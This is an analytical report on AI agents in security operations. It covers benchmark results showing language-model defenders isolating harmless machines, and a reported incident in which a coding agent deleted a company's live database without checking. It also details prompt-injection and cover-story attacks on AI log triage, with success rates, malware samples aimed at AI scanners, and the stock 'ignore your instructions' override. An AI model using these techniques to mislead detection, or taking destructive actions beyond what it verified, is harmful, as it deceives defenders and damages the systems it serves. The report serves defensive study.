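Google's experience shows that a small daily limit can be workable on real logs, but with low recall. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google has used since 2018 to find employees who misuse their access. Fifteen employees volunteered to look for sensitive information outside their normal work while the system ranked everyone in the company. Analysts who investigated the ten highest-ranked people each day, and recognised every attacker they investigated, would have found three or four of the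 15.

That is far below the 61% in Canale's simulation, but at Google the same ten investigations a day had to cover more than 100,000 employees, compared with 200 at the simulated company. Within the simulation, the recall of one fusion pipeline fell from 62% to 32% when Canale multiplied staff and traffic by ten but kept the limit at ten false alarms a day.

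## Language-model agents that contain the wrong machines and accounts

The language model in Canale's pipeline could close an alert or pass it to an analyst, but not act against an attacker. The research firm Omdia counts more than 50 startups building autonomous SOC software, and some agents can now contain a threat themselves. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested language models with that authority in a simulated incident. They usually contained the right target, but about three in ten of their containment actions hit a harmless machine, domain or account. The software carried out those orders correctly, so the error was in the models' choice of target.

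### The OpenSec simulation

In each OpenSec episode, an attacker sends a phishing email, signs in with the stolen password, moves to another machine, opens sensitive data and tries to copy it out of the network. A language model chooses the attacker's moves, but ordinary software limits it to moves that fit the scenario. The defending agent has 15 steps, and at each one it can search the logs, open an alert or an email, isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account. The attack continues while the agent investigates. The agent ends the episode by submitting a report.

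Barnes scores only the agent's actions, so an agent that writes "isolate this machine" in its report but never gives the order gets no credit for containment. Every scenario includes a prompt injection, text the attacker has planted to change what the model does.

jbarnes850 (2026), in *frontier security agents lack restraint*, an essay Barnes published under that username, reports these results for four models, each run on 40 episodes:

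| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment | Wrong actions per right action | Actions that followed a check of trusted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 0.45 | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 0.42 | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 0.44 | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 0.44 | 39.2% |

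Barnes defines the false-positive rate as the share of episodes with at least one wrong containment. In one episode, Sonnet 4.5 correctly isolated a machine at step 12 and then blocked a harmless domain at step 13, so the whole episode counted as a false positive. An agent that took three right actions and one wrong one in every episode would have a false-positive rate of 100%.

The ratio of wrong to right actions is less severe. GPT-5.2 took about three wrong actions for every seven right ones (a ratio of about 0.43), which counts against the essay's claim that an agent with an 82.5% false-positive rate creates more incidents than it resolves. Every episode contains a real attack, so the essay is also wrong when it opens by describing these as episodes the models "should have left alone".

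The last column shows how often the agent had retrieved trusted evidence that mentioned the target before acting against it. The figure is below 55% for all four models. An agent that isolates a machine without first reading a log entry about it fails this check, even if the machine turns out to be compromised. The check tests only whether the agent retrieved such evidence, not whether the evidence pointed to an attack.

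All of these rates depend heavily on the test's set-up. In the version of Barnes's paper dated 3 February 2026, which also used 40 episodes per model, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 made wrong containments in 97% of episodes, DeepSeek in 90% and Sonnet 4.5 in 72%. GPT-5.2 first acted at about step 7 in that version, not step 4. Chance is very unlikely to explain such differences between the versions across all four models, so the scenarios, instructions or scoring probably changed. Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest rate in both sets of results, but the exact percentages mean little outside this test.

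### Restraint or detection

Barnes concludes that the models can detect the attack and lack only restraint. The best evidence is the pattern in GPT-5.2's wrong actions. It repeatedly isolated the machine that the attacker moves to mid-attack, and blocked ordinary business domains such as a billing site and a personnel portal. Barnes argues that the model had learned in training which targets tend to matter and contained them without looking for evidence in the case at hand. Some responders would defend isolating a machine that an attacker is about to reach, which OpenSec counts as an error, but blocking the billing site is harder to defend.

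Sonnet 4.5 waited more than twice as long as GPT-5.2 before acting, yet its ratio of wrong to right actions was almost the same, which suggests that lack of restraint was not the models' only problem. Its lower false-positive rate came mostly from 15 episodes in which it contained nothing, and the attacker reached the data-theft stage in all of them. Sonnet 4.5 made at least one mistake in 18 of the 25 episodes where it acted (72%). Given such small numbers, that is not clearly different from GPT-5.2's 33 out of 40.

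Checking the evidence did not clearly help either. The essay also covers four other models. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked trusted evidence before 72.2% of its actions, the highest share of the eight models, but still took a wrong action in 92.5% of episodes. GPT-5.2 Codex checked before only 35.2% of its actions and first acted at about step 4, but it had the best ratio of wrong actions to right ones, about one to five.

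The results also don't establish that the models' detection was sound. Barnes reports that three of the four models triggered nearly every containment action available to them. An agent that isolates everything will isolate the compromised machine too, without having identified it. The ratio of three wrong to seven right suggests that the models did better than that, but how much better depends on how many harmless targets they could have chosen. Blocking a harmless domain is itself a detection error. If the model had doubted that the domain was malicious and blocked it anyway, that would be a failure of restraint, but OpenSec does not measure the model's confidence.

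*SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 models disk snapshots from ten compromised cloud machines, along with a security product's alerts. The models reliably found the problems the alerts pointed to but struggled to find intrusions that had raised no alert. No model completely detected and repaired the damage on any machine. OpenSec tests detection much less because its attacks all follow one familiar sequence.

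Newer models had replaced all eight of these by late 2026, but newer models are not necessarily more careful. Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 both contained something in every episode. Opus 4.6 took a wrong action in 97.5% of episodes, and it took nearly four wrong actions for every five right ones. Barnes had suggested that Sonnet 4.5 might be cautious because its developer, Anthropic, uses written principles in training that put safety first. The results for the two later Anthropic models make that explanation less likely.

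### What the score rewards

OpenSec gives an agent one point for each right containment and takes away half a point for each wrong one. If p is the probability that a target is malicious, the expected gain from containing it is

p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5

which is positive whenever p is above one third. An agent that maximised its score would therefore isolate a machine that was probably innocent. The penalty also has a cap. According to OpenSec (2026), the project's leaderboard page, an agent can lose at most one point for each type of action, so a third wrong isolation costs nothing. In the February version of the paper, GPT-5.2 had the highest score of the four models and Sonnet 4.5 the lowest.

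An agent that misses the attack fails to earn points but is not otherwise penalised. Barnes left out a further penalty on purpose, to concentrate on wrong actions. An agent that does nothing would also score a perfect 0% false-positive rate, so that rate is only informative alongside the share of episodes in which the agent acted. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes a more balanced test in which the agent must justify each containment against the resulting loss of service and predict what will happen if nobody acts.

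There is no human baseline, and Barnes's labels of "uncalibrated" and "partially calibrated" come from comparing the models with one another. An experienced analyst with 15 steps and an attack in progress might also isolate one machine too many. The samples are also small. With 40 episodes, Sonnet 4.5's 45% is compatible with a true rate of about 31% to 60%, and GPT-5.2's 82.5% with a true rate of about 68% to 91%. The essay mentions only 20 evaluation scenarios of standard difficulty while the paper mentions 40, so each model may have seen the same scenarios twice.

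The test settings may have limited some models' performance. OpenSec limited each response to 600 tokens and did not ask for extra reasoning, so Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 used none. A company would probably allow more reasoning for a decision that could take a server offline. Kimi K2.5, which reasons by default, did no better than most models, but it had the same token limit.

OpenSec's largest gap is that it has no harmless episodes. Nearly all the alerts a SOC receives concern legitimate activity, but the test can't measure how often an agent would isolate something when there was no attack.

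### Injected text and an attempt at training

Barnes sorted the prompt injections into three tiers. Crude ones, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, affected the models in at most 7.5% of episodes. Injections disguised as normal SOC material, such as a fake security advisory or log entry, affected GPT-5.2 in 25% of episodes, Sonnet 4.5 in 20%, and both DeepSeek 3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in 15%. The two later Claude models were more susceptible, at 42.5% for Sonnet 4.6 and 45% for Opus 4.6. The third tier used several steps or several languages and affected no model in more than 15% of episodes.

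The test counts an injection as successful if the agent later makes a tool call containing text that appeared only in the injection. This can overstate the harm, because it would count a log search for a suspicious domain named in the injection, which an analyst might also run. It can also miss an injection that causes the agent to do nothing. Because every scenario contains an injection, the test cannot separate mistakes the model makes on its own from those an attacker causes.

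Barnes also tried to train Qwen3-4B, the small model that Canale used, with reinforcement learning on the components of the OpenSec score. After training, the model contained something in 75% of episodes and made a wrong containment in 70%, but it contained only 47.5% of the real targets. It submitted a report in a quarter of episodes.

The training results are inconclusive, mainly because they lack figures for the same model before training. Barnes compared the trained model with Sonnet 4.5 instead. When Sonnet's containment rate was 85%, the paper said that the trained model had learned to act less often. After that figure changed to 62.5%, the essay said that training had made the model act more often, although the trained model's own results had not changed.

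### Other agents with authority to act

Canale also tested automatic containment in the same two-day world with 73 attacks. The agent isolated the person, machine or service whenever the model labelled an alert "malicious" with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. It took 16 actions a day, two of them wrong. The wrong actions included isolating an engineer who was repairing a fault. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced the total to 14 actions a day, 1.3 of them wrong.

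The agent contained 17 attacks, in a median of 8.9 minutes. Simulated analysts who reviewed every alert were slower, with a median of 28.7 minutes, but contained 32. They had to review 76 alerts a day instead of six. Canale attributes the agent's missed attacks to alerts that the model had closed as benign. A real company should expect a larger share of wrong actions than one in eight. If the company in the study had one attack a month and the same amount of harmless activity, two wrong isolations a day would add up to about 60 a month, against at most a few correct ones.

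A small live test had similar results on easy cases and much worse results on the rest. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) connected a 14-billion-parameter open-weight model to a working SIEM and sent it 54 alerts from three staged attacks. The model could choose only from a fixed list of actions, such as blocking a network address or disabling an account, and ordinary software turned its choice into a command. It proposed 41 actions, including 36 blocks in response to the first attack, which was password guessing. All 36 were on the attacker's address.

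The other two attacks produced 28 alerts and five proposals, and none of the proposals was fully right. In one, the model correctly proposed stopping a malicious program but took the target from the wrong field of the alert. In the other four, an attacker was using a valid account, and the model proposed blocking the attacker's address instead of disabling the account, which would have left the attacker free to sign in from another address. Every action in this test needed human approval, so the system carried out none of them. Koutidis and colleagues point out that a format check would have rejected the wrong target anyway. It would not have rejected the four address blocks, which were valid commands that didn't solve the problem.

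Tests that measure only the attacker's progress make the agents look better. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time in networks without an active defender, and 0% to 55% of the time in networks with a language-model defender. In a military scenario with 15 machines, Opus 4.6 kept the attacker from compromising any of them. This is consistent with its poor result in OpenSec, because an agent that isolates machines freely will stop many attackers.

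A vendor's test can leave out wrongful containment because of the tools it gives the agent. Elastic runs more than two dozen models through a staged intrusion. The agent can open real cases and create real chat channels, but it has no tool for isolating a machine. Every run contains an intrusion, so escalating it is always correct.

### Reinforcement-learning defenders

Other researchers use reinforcement learning to train defenders on simulated networks, without a language model. The most widely used simulations come from a series of public competitions called CAGE. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes the second CAGE simulation as a company network of 13 machines in three sections, where the attacker must get through the first two to reach a target in the third. The defender sees four bits of information about each machine, far less than a SOC would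 have.

*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) examines two leading defenders from the fourth CAGE competition, which has a larger network and several cooperating defenders. One of them, KEEP, restored machines from a clean copy an average of 77 times per 500-step episode. An attacker was on the machine just before the restore finished in only 45.6% of cases, so about 42 restores per episode wiped a clean machine. Choosing machines at random would have been right about 19% of the time.

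For about 72% of its restores, KEEP had received a warning sign about the machine at some point. But the sign could be old, or it could be one of the false alerts that the simulation's harmless users produce by design. OpenSec's check for trusted evidence has the same limitation, since an agent can look at evidence about a machine and still draw the wrong conclusion.

The competition's scoring gives a defender little reason to avoid such mistakes, because the penalty for a wrong restore is small compared with the damage an attacker can do if left alone. A restore loses one point whether or not the machine was compromised, while a defender that does nothing scores about −6,593. KEEP scores about −191.

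The score can also change without any change on the network. The simulator ignores an order sent to a defender that is still busy with its last action, but it deducts points anyway if the order was a restore. When Rice and colleagues switched off the feature that makes the second defender, H-MARL, wait for its last action to finish, its score fell from −136 to −282, although it carried out the same actions. Scores also vary by chance. Two runs of the same KEEP program on the same 100 scenarios differed by up to 14.9 points, while the top two entries on the competition's leaderboard are less than five points apart.

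Language models may be able to replace some of these defenders. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reports that one, without retraining, matched the score of the best reinforcement-learning entry in the second CAGE competition. Avoiding retraining helps a company whose network keeps changing, but equal scores do not show that the two defenders disrupted the same number of clean machines.

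Rice and colleagues know of no deployed defender that learned its responses through reinforcement learning. Companies already automate containment, but they use hand-written playbooks that isolate or reinstall a machine when a signature matches.

### The lack of public incidents

No public report appears to document a language-model defence agent isolating the wrong machine or locking the wrong account on a live network. The lack of reports is weak evidence that such mistakes don't happen, because companies have little reason to publicise them and the employees affected would probably take them for ordinary outages.

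The closest documented case involved a coding agent with no security role. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* reports that the agent, a Cursor product running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment for PocketOS, which makes car rental software. When it found a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that held the company's live database and its backups.

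When asked afterwards, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. That explanation may be wrong, but the deletion fits the pattern in OpenSec of acting on a target without examining it first. The surrounding software also failed to prevent the deletion. The agent could use a credential that allowed it to delete live data, and the cloud provider, Railway, carried out such commands immediately, although deletions made through its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway recovered the data and now applies the same 48-hour delay to deletions by agents.

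## Attackers who write the evidence that the defence reads

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database misjudged its surroundings with no attacker involved. Attackers can also cause such misjudgements on purpose, because they write part of the record that the defence relies on. Anyone who tries to sign in chooses a user name, which the server logs even if the attempt fails. Anyone who requests a web page chooses the address and the text that identifies the browser. An intruder already inside the network chooses file names and command lines. Logging software copies all of this exactly, because an altered copy would be poor evidence.

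An attacker who plants text in a document or web page has to hope that someone's language model will retrieve it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that logs remove this difficulty, because the defender stores the attacker's request along with any message to the model that it contains. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, describe the same exposure in cloud storage, where users choose file names and the provider logs them word for word. They add that decoy systems increase the exposure, because an intruder who suspects a decoy can expect a defender to read whatever they write there.

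An attacker may want the defence to close an alert about a real attack, or to act against something legitimate. Causing the second error does not require AI. If a system locks an account after several wrong passwords, anyone who knows the user name can lock out the account's owner.

### Skynet and the first instructions to AI analysts

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a malicious program called Skynet to VirusTotal. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the program contained a plain-English passage that had no function in the code. In it, the malware's writer told any language model reading the passage to forget its earlier instructions, take up an unrelated task and answer that it had found no malware. This technique is called prompt injection, and Check Point's *AI Evasion* describes Skynet as the first documented case of malware that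 tries it against AI-based detection.

The attempt failed when Check Point gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 models, which both carried on with their analysis. The program looked half-finished, since it collected files from the victim's computer but only printed them on the screen. The researchers could only guess at the author's motive. Skynet is therefore evidence that someone had thought of the attack, but little evidence of how well a more careful version would work.

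### Four kinds of injected text

Pandey and Bhujang tested the idea on logs. For each test they generated 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks, and added text to one attacker-controlled field in every malicious entry. They compared four kinds of text:

- A direct override orders the model to ignore its instructions.
- A persona hijack claims to come from someone in authority, such as a SOC administrator who has approved the activity.
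- Context manipulation imitates the formatting around the log, so that the entry seems to end and a verdict seems to follow.
- An obfuscated instruction looks like encoded data.

The model, GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model from 2024), had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The researchers ran every combination with no defence and with each of three simple defences. The first marked each field with tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The other two did the same, but one also filtered out suspicious phrases, and the other used software to restrict the output to a short list of answers.

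The table gives the share of malicious entries for which the model applied a benign label, omitted or played down the attack in its summary, or recommended no action. Direct overrides never got a malicious entry labelled benign, and obfuscated instructions failed at all three tasks, but the other two kinds often worked.

| Task and kind of text | No defence | Marked fields | Marked fields and filter | Marked fields and fixed answers |
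|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, persona hijack | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, context manipulation | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, persona hijack | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, context manipulation | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response, persona hijack | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Response, context manipulation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Each rate has a margin of error of up to about nine percentage points, so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The paper's overall average falls from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with fixed answers, but half of the tests in that average used the two kinds of text that almost never worked. For persona hijacks and context manipulation alone, the average falls from about 51% to about 24%.

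Summaries were the weakest point. Context manipulation succeeded in 96% of them. The manipulated summaries left out the attack or described it mildly, but none explicitly called the event benign. Software that searched the summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures, and an analyst who read only the summary would have had no reason to open the log.

Every malicious entry contained injected text, so the study does not directly measure how often GPT-4o-mini would have missed the attacks without it. The zero rates for obfuscated instructions suggest that it would rarely have missed them, unless the odd-looking text made the model more likely to flag the entries.

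The researchers also built a simulated analyst, ordinary software calibrated on earlier published findings. It predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time without a defence, but none succeeded against GPT-4o-mini when it was labelling. A company that tests its agent only with the well-known "ignore your instructions" messages could therefore get a perfect result and still be exposed to other kinds.

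### Cover stories

Canale ran similar tests on Gemini 4 and the smaller flash-lite. The first added fixed, instruction-like strings to fields an intruder could write, and compared each case with the same case without the string. The strings did not cause Gemini 4 to close any attacks. They caused flash-lite to close one, but also to keep open three that it would otherwise have closed. The numbers are small, and in one version of the test the injected text reached Gemini 4 in only seven cases. Still, the result agrees with Pandey and Bhujang's on direct overrides, and with OpenSec, where crude orders rarely affected the agents.

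In Canale's second test, another language model played an adaptive attacker. It wrote a string for fields the attacker controlled, checked whether the triage model had closed the case, and tried again if the case was still open.

| | Flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without injected text | 19 | 4 |
| Remaining cases | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one attempt | 6 (22%) | 4 (17%) |
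| Closed after four attempts | 10 (37%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed after eight attempts | 15 (56%) | Not tested |

The strings that worked were explanations of the activity, not orders. In them, an engineering team had approved a debugging session, a command was a routine health check, or an emergency sign-in belonged to a maintenance ticket. Flash-lite closed 34 of 46 attacks, including those it closed without such a string, and Gemini 4 closed eight of 28.

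Chance may account for part of Gemini 4's result. Its verdict on the same alert can vary, and in the fixed-string test about 10% of verdicts changed for reasons unrelated to the text. At that rate, two or three of the 24 cases could have changed by chance on the first attempt. Flash-lite's steady rise from six cases to 15 is harder to explain by chance.

The attacker in this test was also told the model's verdict, which real intruders seldom learn from a SOC. They can only notice that nobody has locked them out. The first-attempt success rates of 22% and 17% don't depend on feedback, so they are a better guide to what an intruder could expect. Repeated attempts are also risky, since the model called the case malicious in more than 80% of all attempts.

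Intruders could instead try out their injected text on their own model. Canale replayed the strings from this test against the small Qwen3-4B model after one pass of supervised training. The model closed 28% of the attack cases without the injected text and 36% to 40% with it, even though the strings were not written for that model.

### Why a false explanation is harder to filter

An instruction to an AI does not belong in a user name or a command line, so software can delete it or raise an alert about it without losing anything an analyst needs. Software cannot handle a stated reason for using emergency access the same way, because the form has a field for it and honest engineers fill that field with the same kinds of sentences.

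Canale's triage prompt required the model to treat every field as data and never as an instruction. The cover stories worked within that rule because the model read them as statements about the activity and accepted them as true. Deleting all such statements would remove one of the few clues that separate a benign trigger from an attack, so analysts would again have to review many of the false alarms that the model had been closing.

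Bayes' rule shows why an unchecked statement is weak evidence of innocence. Suppose that a third of legitimate emergency sign-ins mention a maintenance ticket. If intruders never mentioned one, a ticket number would be excellent evidence of innocence. But intruders can easily type a number, and if they all do, a ticket number is three times as likely in an attack as in legitimate use. An alert that contains one then deserves more suspicion than an alert that does not. A ticket number is useful evidence of innocence only if somebody looks it up.

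In Canale's test, the model could not do that because its context included no list of tickets. An analyst with the same information might have believed some of the stories too.

### How far the fixed policy helped

Canale's fixed policy, which limits the alerts a model may close, roughly halved the attacker's success rate. The rate after eight attempts against flash-lite fell from 56% to 30%, and the rate after four attempts against Gemini 4 fell from 17% to 8%.

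A cover story cannot get around the policy's rule about high-risk alerts, because the software calculates the risk score from detector signals alone. An intruder can keep the score low only by doing fewer things that look suspicious. The policy's confidence check is weaker protection, because a story that misleads the model probably also raises its confidence.

In the complete pipeline, the attacker tried to hide seven attacks whose outcome depended on Gemini 4, with four attempts at each. All seven stayed in the analysts' queue. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert twice, but each time another alert about the same attack stayed open, on a person or machine whose records the attacker could not write to. This is encouraging evidence for linked fusion, which raises those extra alerts. With only seven attacks, though, the attacker's true success rate could be as high as about one in three.

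### Attempts by real attackers in 2026

In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) uses the term "AI-analysis evasion" for the techniques that malware authors are developing to obstruct automated AI analysis. Several security companies documented examples in 2026.

Cloudflare uses language models to check Workers, small programs that customers run on its network, for abuse. Its *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) reports that in March the company found scripts containing hidden text meant to sway the AI auditor. Cloudflare then added reassuring comments, addressed to AI systems, to 100 scripts it knew to be malicious or abusive, and ran seven models on them in 18,400 calls.

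As few as 20 comments cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. With more than 1,000 comments, detection recovered in some models, apparently because the repetition looked suspicious. Across all the models, detection was worst, at 53%, when comments made up less than 1% of the file. Cloudflare concludes that a small proportion of comments deceives models best, but file size may explain part of this effect. A few comments make up a tiny share of a file only if the file is large, and large files were hard to judge anyway. Above three megabytes, detection fell to between 12% and 18% whether or not the file contained comments. An attacker who hides a few malicious lines in a large amount of ordinary library code may not need to add comments aimed at the model.

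Other attackers have tried to make the AI tool stop its analysis. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* describes Mac malware that SentinelOne's researchers link to North Korea. The malware contained 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, disk errors and repeated failures, which imitated the internal messages of an AI triage tool. Apple's built-in antivirus software had flagged the file with an ordinary signature, which such messages cannot influence.

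A Russia-aligned group that attacks Ukrainian targets tried to exploit the safety training of language models. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) reports that the group's script included a comment asking for help with making a nuclear weapon. ESET, the Slovak security company that found it, believes the aim was to make a model refuse to continue before it read the part of the script that downloads more malware. ESET warns in *GuardBreaker* (2026) that such a refusal could help the attackers.

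The effect of a refusal depends on the software around the model. If that software records an unanswered file as clean, the refusal becomes a false negative. If it sends the file to another detector or a person, the comment only brings the file more scrutiny. The problem can also arise without any trick by an attacker, as when GPT-5's safety filter interrupted investigations in SIABench.

ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), a Japanese summary of ESET's analysis, adds cases from public collections of software components. One malicious package contained instructions for AI scanners to report it as clean. Another contained a short phrase repeated tens of thousands of times to fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, before the model reached the harmful code.

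All of these are confirmed attempts, but no public account appears to identify a victim whose AI tool missed the malware because of the planted text. This is only weak reassurance, since researchers mostly study samples that some defence has caught. The known cases may also be unrepresentative. Investigators can easily recognise a message addressed to an AI once they open the file, but few would record an intruder's false note about routine maintenance as an attack on a language model, because it looks like an ordinary lie.

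### Making security software remove its owner's data

Antivirus products still rely partly on byte patterns, short sequences taken from known malware. Because these patterns can also match harmless text, an outsider who gets such text into someone else's file may cause the scanner to quarantine or delete the whole file.

In *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2016), Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues showed that attackers can make antivirus scanners flag harmless files. They inferred 1,147 byte patterns from five scanners, four of them commercial, without access to the vendors' databases. When they placed the patterns in harmless Windows programs such as Calculator, 68% of the patterns still set off the scanner they came from. The share ranged from 23% for one product to 95% for another, so careful design makes a large difference. The weak products checked only whether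 the pattern was present, not whether it was part of working malicious code.

The attack works remotely because many programs store what strangers send them in one large file. A server keeps all its sign-in attempts in one log, and some mail programs keep a whole inbox in one file. Wressnegger and colleagues got scanners to remove a sign-in log and a mailbox, and to block a browser's store of cookies. Losing the sign-in log destroys the evidence of password guessing and can disable tools that read the log to block the guesser.

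A hand-written signature without enough context causes this false positive. The automatic response makes the error worse by quarantining or deleting the whole file, although only one entry matched. The attack works only if the scanner is set to do this automatically, which was the default in several products.

Seven years later, Bar and Cohen (2023), two researchers at the security company SafeBreach, found the same weakness in modern endpoint products. *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish* describes how they made Microsoft Defender and Kaspersky's Linux product delete web-server logs and whole databases without signing in to the machines. Attackers can write to a database through a website's forms, because the site stores what visitors type. Bar and Cohen report that products from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne were not vulnerable, because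 these relied on machine learning instead of byte patterns. Attackers can still cause false positives in a learned model by other methods, such as poisoning its training data until it flags legitimate programs.

Microsoft released a fix in April 2023 and a second in December. Bar and Cohen (2024), in *EDR = Erase Data Remotely*, found ways around both. After the second, they listed three routes as closed and ten as still open, including those to four kinds of database. The second fix also created a new gap by exempting files with the structure of a certain type of database. The researchers could give known malware enough of that structure to escape detection.

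Microsoft replied that it had improved its detection and built-in exemptions, that customers could set Defender to take no automatic action, and that its approach struck "a good balance" between risk and function. Kaspersky did not consider the problem a security vulnerability but said it was planning improvements. The problem is hard to fix because malware could hide in databases and logs if scanners ignored them. But a company whose website has just lost its customer database would probably disagree with Microsoft about the balance, even if it could restore the file from quarantine.

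SafeBreach had reported a different flaw in 2022, which vendors found easier to fix. *Aikido Turning EDRs to Malicious Wipers* (Yair, 2022) showed that an attacker with an ordinary account on a computer could change what a security product deleted. The product correctly identified a malicious file, but the attacker switched the target before the product deleted it. According to eSecurity Planet, more than half of 11 products were vulnerable, and the vendors worked with SafeBreach on fixes before it published the finding. The fault was in the software that carried out the response, so a patch could correct it without changing what the product detects.

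### Could an attacker provoke a language-model agent?

The same trick could in principle work on an agent that isolates machines. Manivannan and Alharthi warn that planted text could add false signs of an intrusion to an agent's report, or lead the agent to use its tools outside the investigation. An attacker might then get the defence to shut down a healthy server.

The experiments provide little evidence of how likely this is. Pandey and Bhujang measured only whether injected text hid an attack, and so did Canale. In Canale's fixed-string test, Gemini 4 was more likely to call a case malicious when it contained instruction-like text. That was correct because every case was an attack, but if the same text appeared in the records of an innocent person's account, the same response would be a false positive. Attackers could therefore find it easier to cause a false positive than to hide an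 attack, since even a clumsy message might be enough.

### What each defence leaves open

Marking untrusted text as data takes little effort and is clearly worth doing, since it cut persona hijacks against GPT-4o-mini's labels from 68% to 15%. It protected summaries much less, and it cannot stop a cover story. Manivannan and Alharthi propose a stricter version that separates the fields the cloud provider generates from those that users supply. Software would shorten and escape the user-supplied text before passing it to a model, and would never use that text to group events. Their prototype follows only the last of these rules, and they say that nobody should deploy such a system without the rest.

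Keeping hostile text away from the model altogether would be safer still, and SentinelOne's researchers advise developers to be ready to do this. But an attacker can put misleading text in the same command line that runs the attack, and a model that cannot see that command line may miss the attack.

Filters remove only the phrases that someone thought to list, which is the usual weakness of signatures. Restricting the model to a few permitted answers keeps an attacker's wording out of the report but does not ensure that the model picks the right answer. In Pandey and Bhujang's labelling test, persona hijacks succeeded more often with fixed answers (33%) than with marked fields alone (15%), a gap too large to be chance. They argue that the false claim has already influenced the model by the time the software limits its output.

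ESET recommends that no single model should decide whether code is safe, and that a missing answer should trigger further checks. This handles refusals and crashes well, but it also lets attackers create extra work for defenders, because a person or another system must examine each file that a model refuses to read.

Wressnegger and colleagues suggest countering planted byte patterns by storing each sender's content in a separate file, so that a scanner removes only the attacker's own message. That suits email, but a server could not practically keep a separate file for every sign-in attempt. Encrypting stored data hides the patterns from the scanner, but it also hides the data from other tools that need to read it. A scanner at the network's edge could block the text earlier, but only if it used the same patterns as the scanner on the computer, and fewer than one in ten patterns fully matched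 another vendor's.

The most promising defence against cover stories is to check claims against records that the attacker cannot write. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a model should have to cite the fields behind any benign verdict, and should recommend inaction only if software can verify the evidence. The second condition is the important one because a model can accurately cite a justification that the intruder typed. Ordinary software could look up a ticket that the model cites, check that it covers this machine at this hour, and stop the model from closing the alert if it does not.

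Neither Canale nor Pandey and Bhujang measured how well such checks work. The checks would add to analysts' work, because plenty of legitimate activity has no ticket and those alerts would go back to them. The records also have to be ones the intruder can't create or change. Someone who has taken over an engineer's account may be able to open a maintenance ticket before starting the attack, and the lookup would then find a ticket that makes the attack look legitimate.

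## When a machine may contain a threat without human approval

An alert seldom proves an attack, and an intruder may have written part of the evidence. A company that lets software isolate machines or lock accounts therefore has to decide how strong the evidence must be before the software acts without human approval. The answer depends on how much harm would come from a mistaken containment or from a failure to contain a real attack, so it differs from one machine to the next.

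### A cost rule

Suppose an alert has a probability p of concerning a real attack, and the software can either contain the target now or wait for a person. Let L be the loss that immediate action avoids if the attack is real, and D the cost of the disruption if it is not. Acting now has an expected cost of (1 − p)D, and waiting has an expected cost of pL. Acting is cheaper when

pL > (1 − p)D, or p > D / (D + L)

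In an invented example, wrongly isolating an employee's laptop costs $500 in lost work, while leaving an intruder on it costs $50,000. The software should therefore isolate the laptop when the chance of a real intrusion is above 500 / 50,500, or about 1%. Wrongly isolating the server everyone signs in through costs $400,000, and leaving an intruder there costs $600,000, so the threshold is 40%. If an alert has a 10% chance of being real, the software should isolate the laptop but leave the decision about the server to a person.

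L covers only the damage done during the wait. If an analyst answers within minutes, L for the laptop might be $2,000, which raises the threshold to 20%. At night, with nobody on shift, the wait could last hours, so a company can sensibly give the same software more freedom then than during the day.

OpenSec's scoring, which made containment worthwhile at any probability above one third, is the same rule with D set at half of L.

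### Where the rule breaks down

The detector in this report's first worked example has a precision of 1.9%, which is above the laptop's 1% threshold. If the software applied the rule to every alert, it would wrongly isolate about 1,000 laptops a day, at a cost of $500,000, to stop 19 malicious events. The savings would exceed that cost if the 19 events were separate attacks that would each cause a $50,000 loss. But one intrusion usually sets off many alerts, and if the 19 events belong to two intrusions, the software saves at most $100,000. L must therefore include only the additional loss that each containment prevents, given what the software has already contained.

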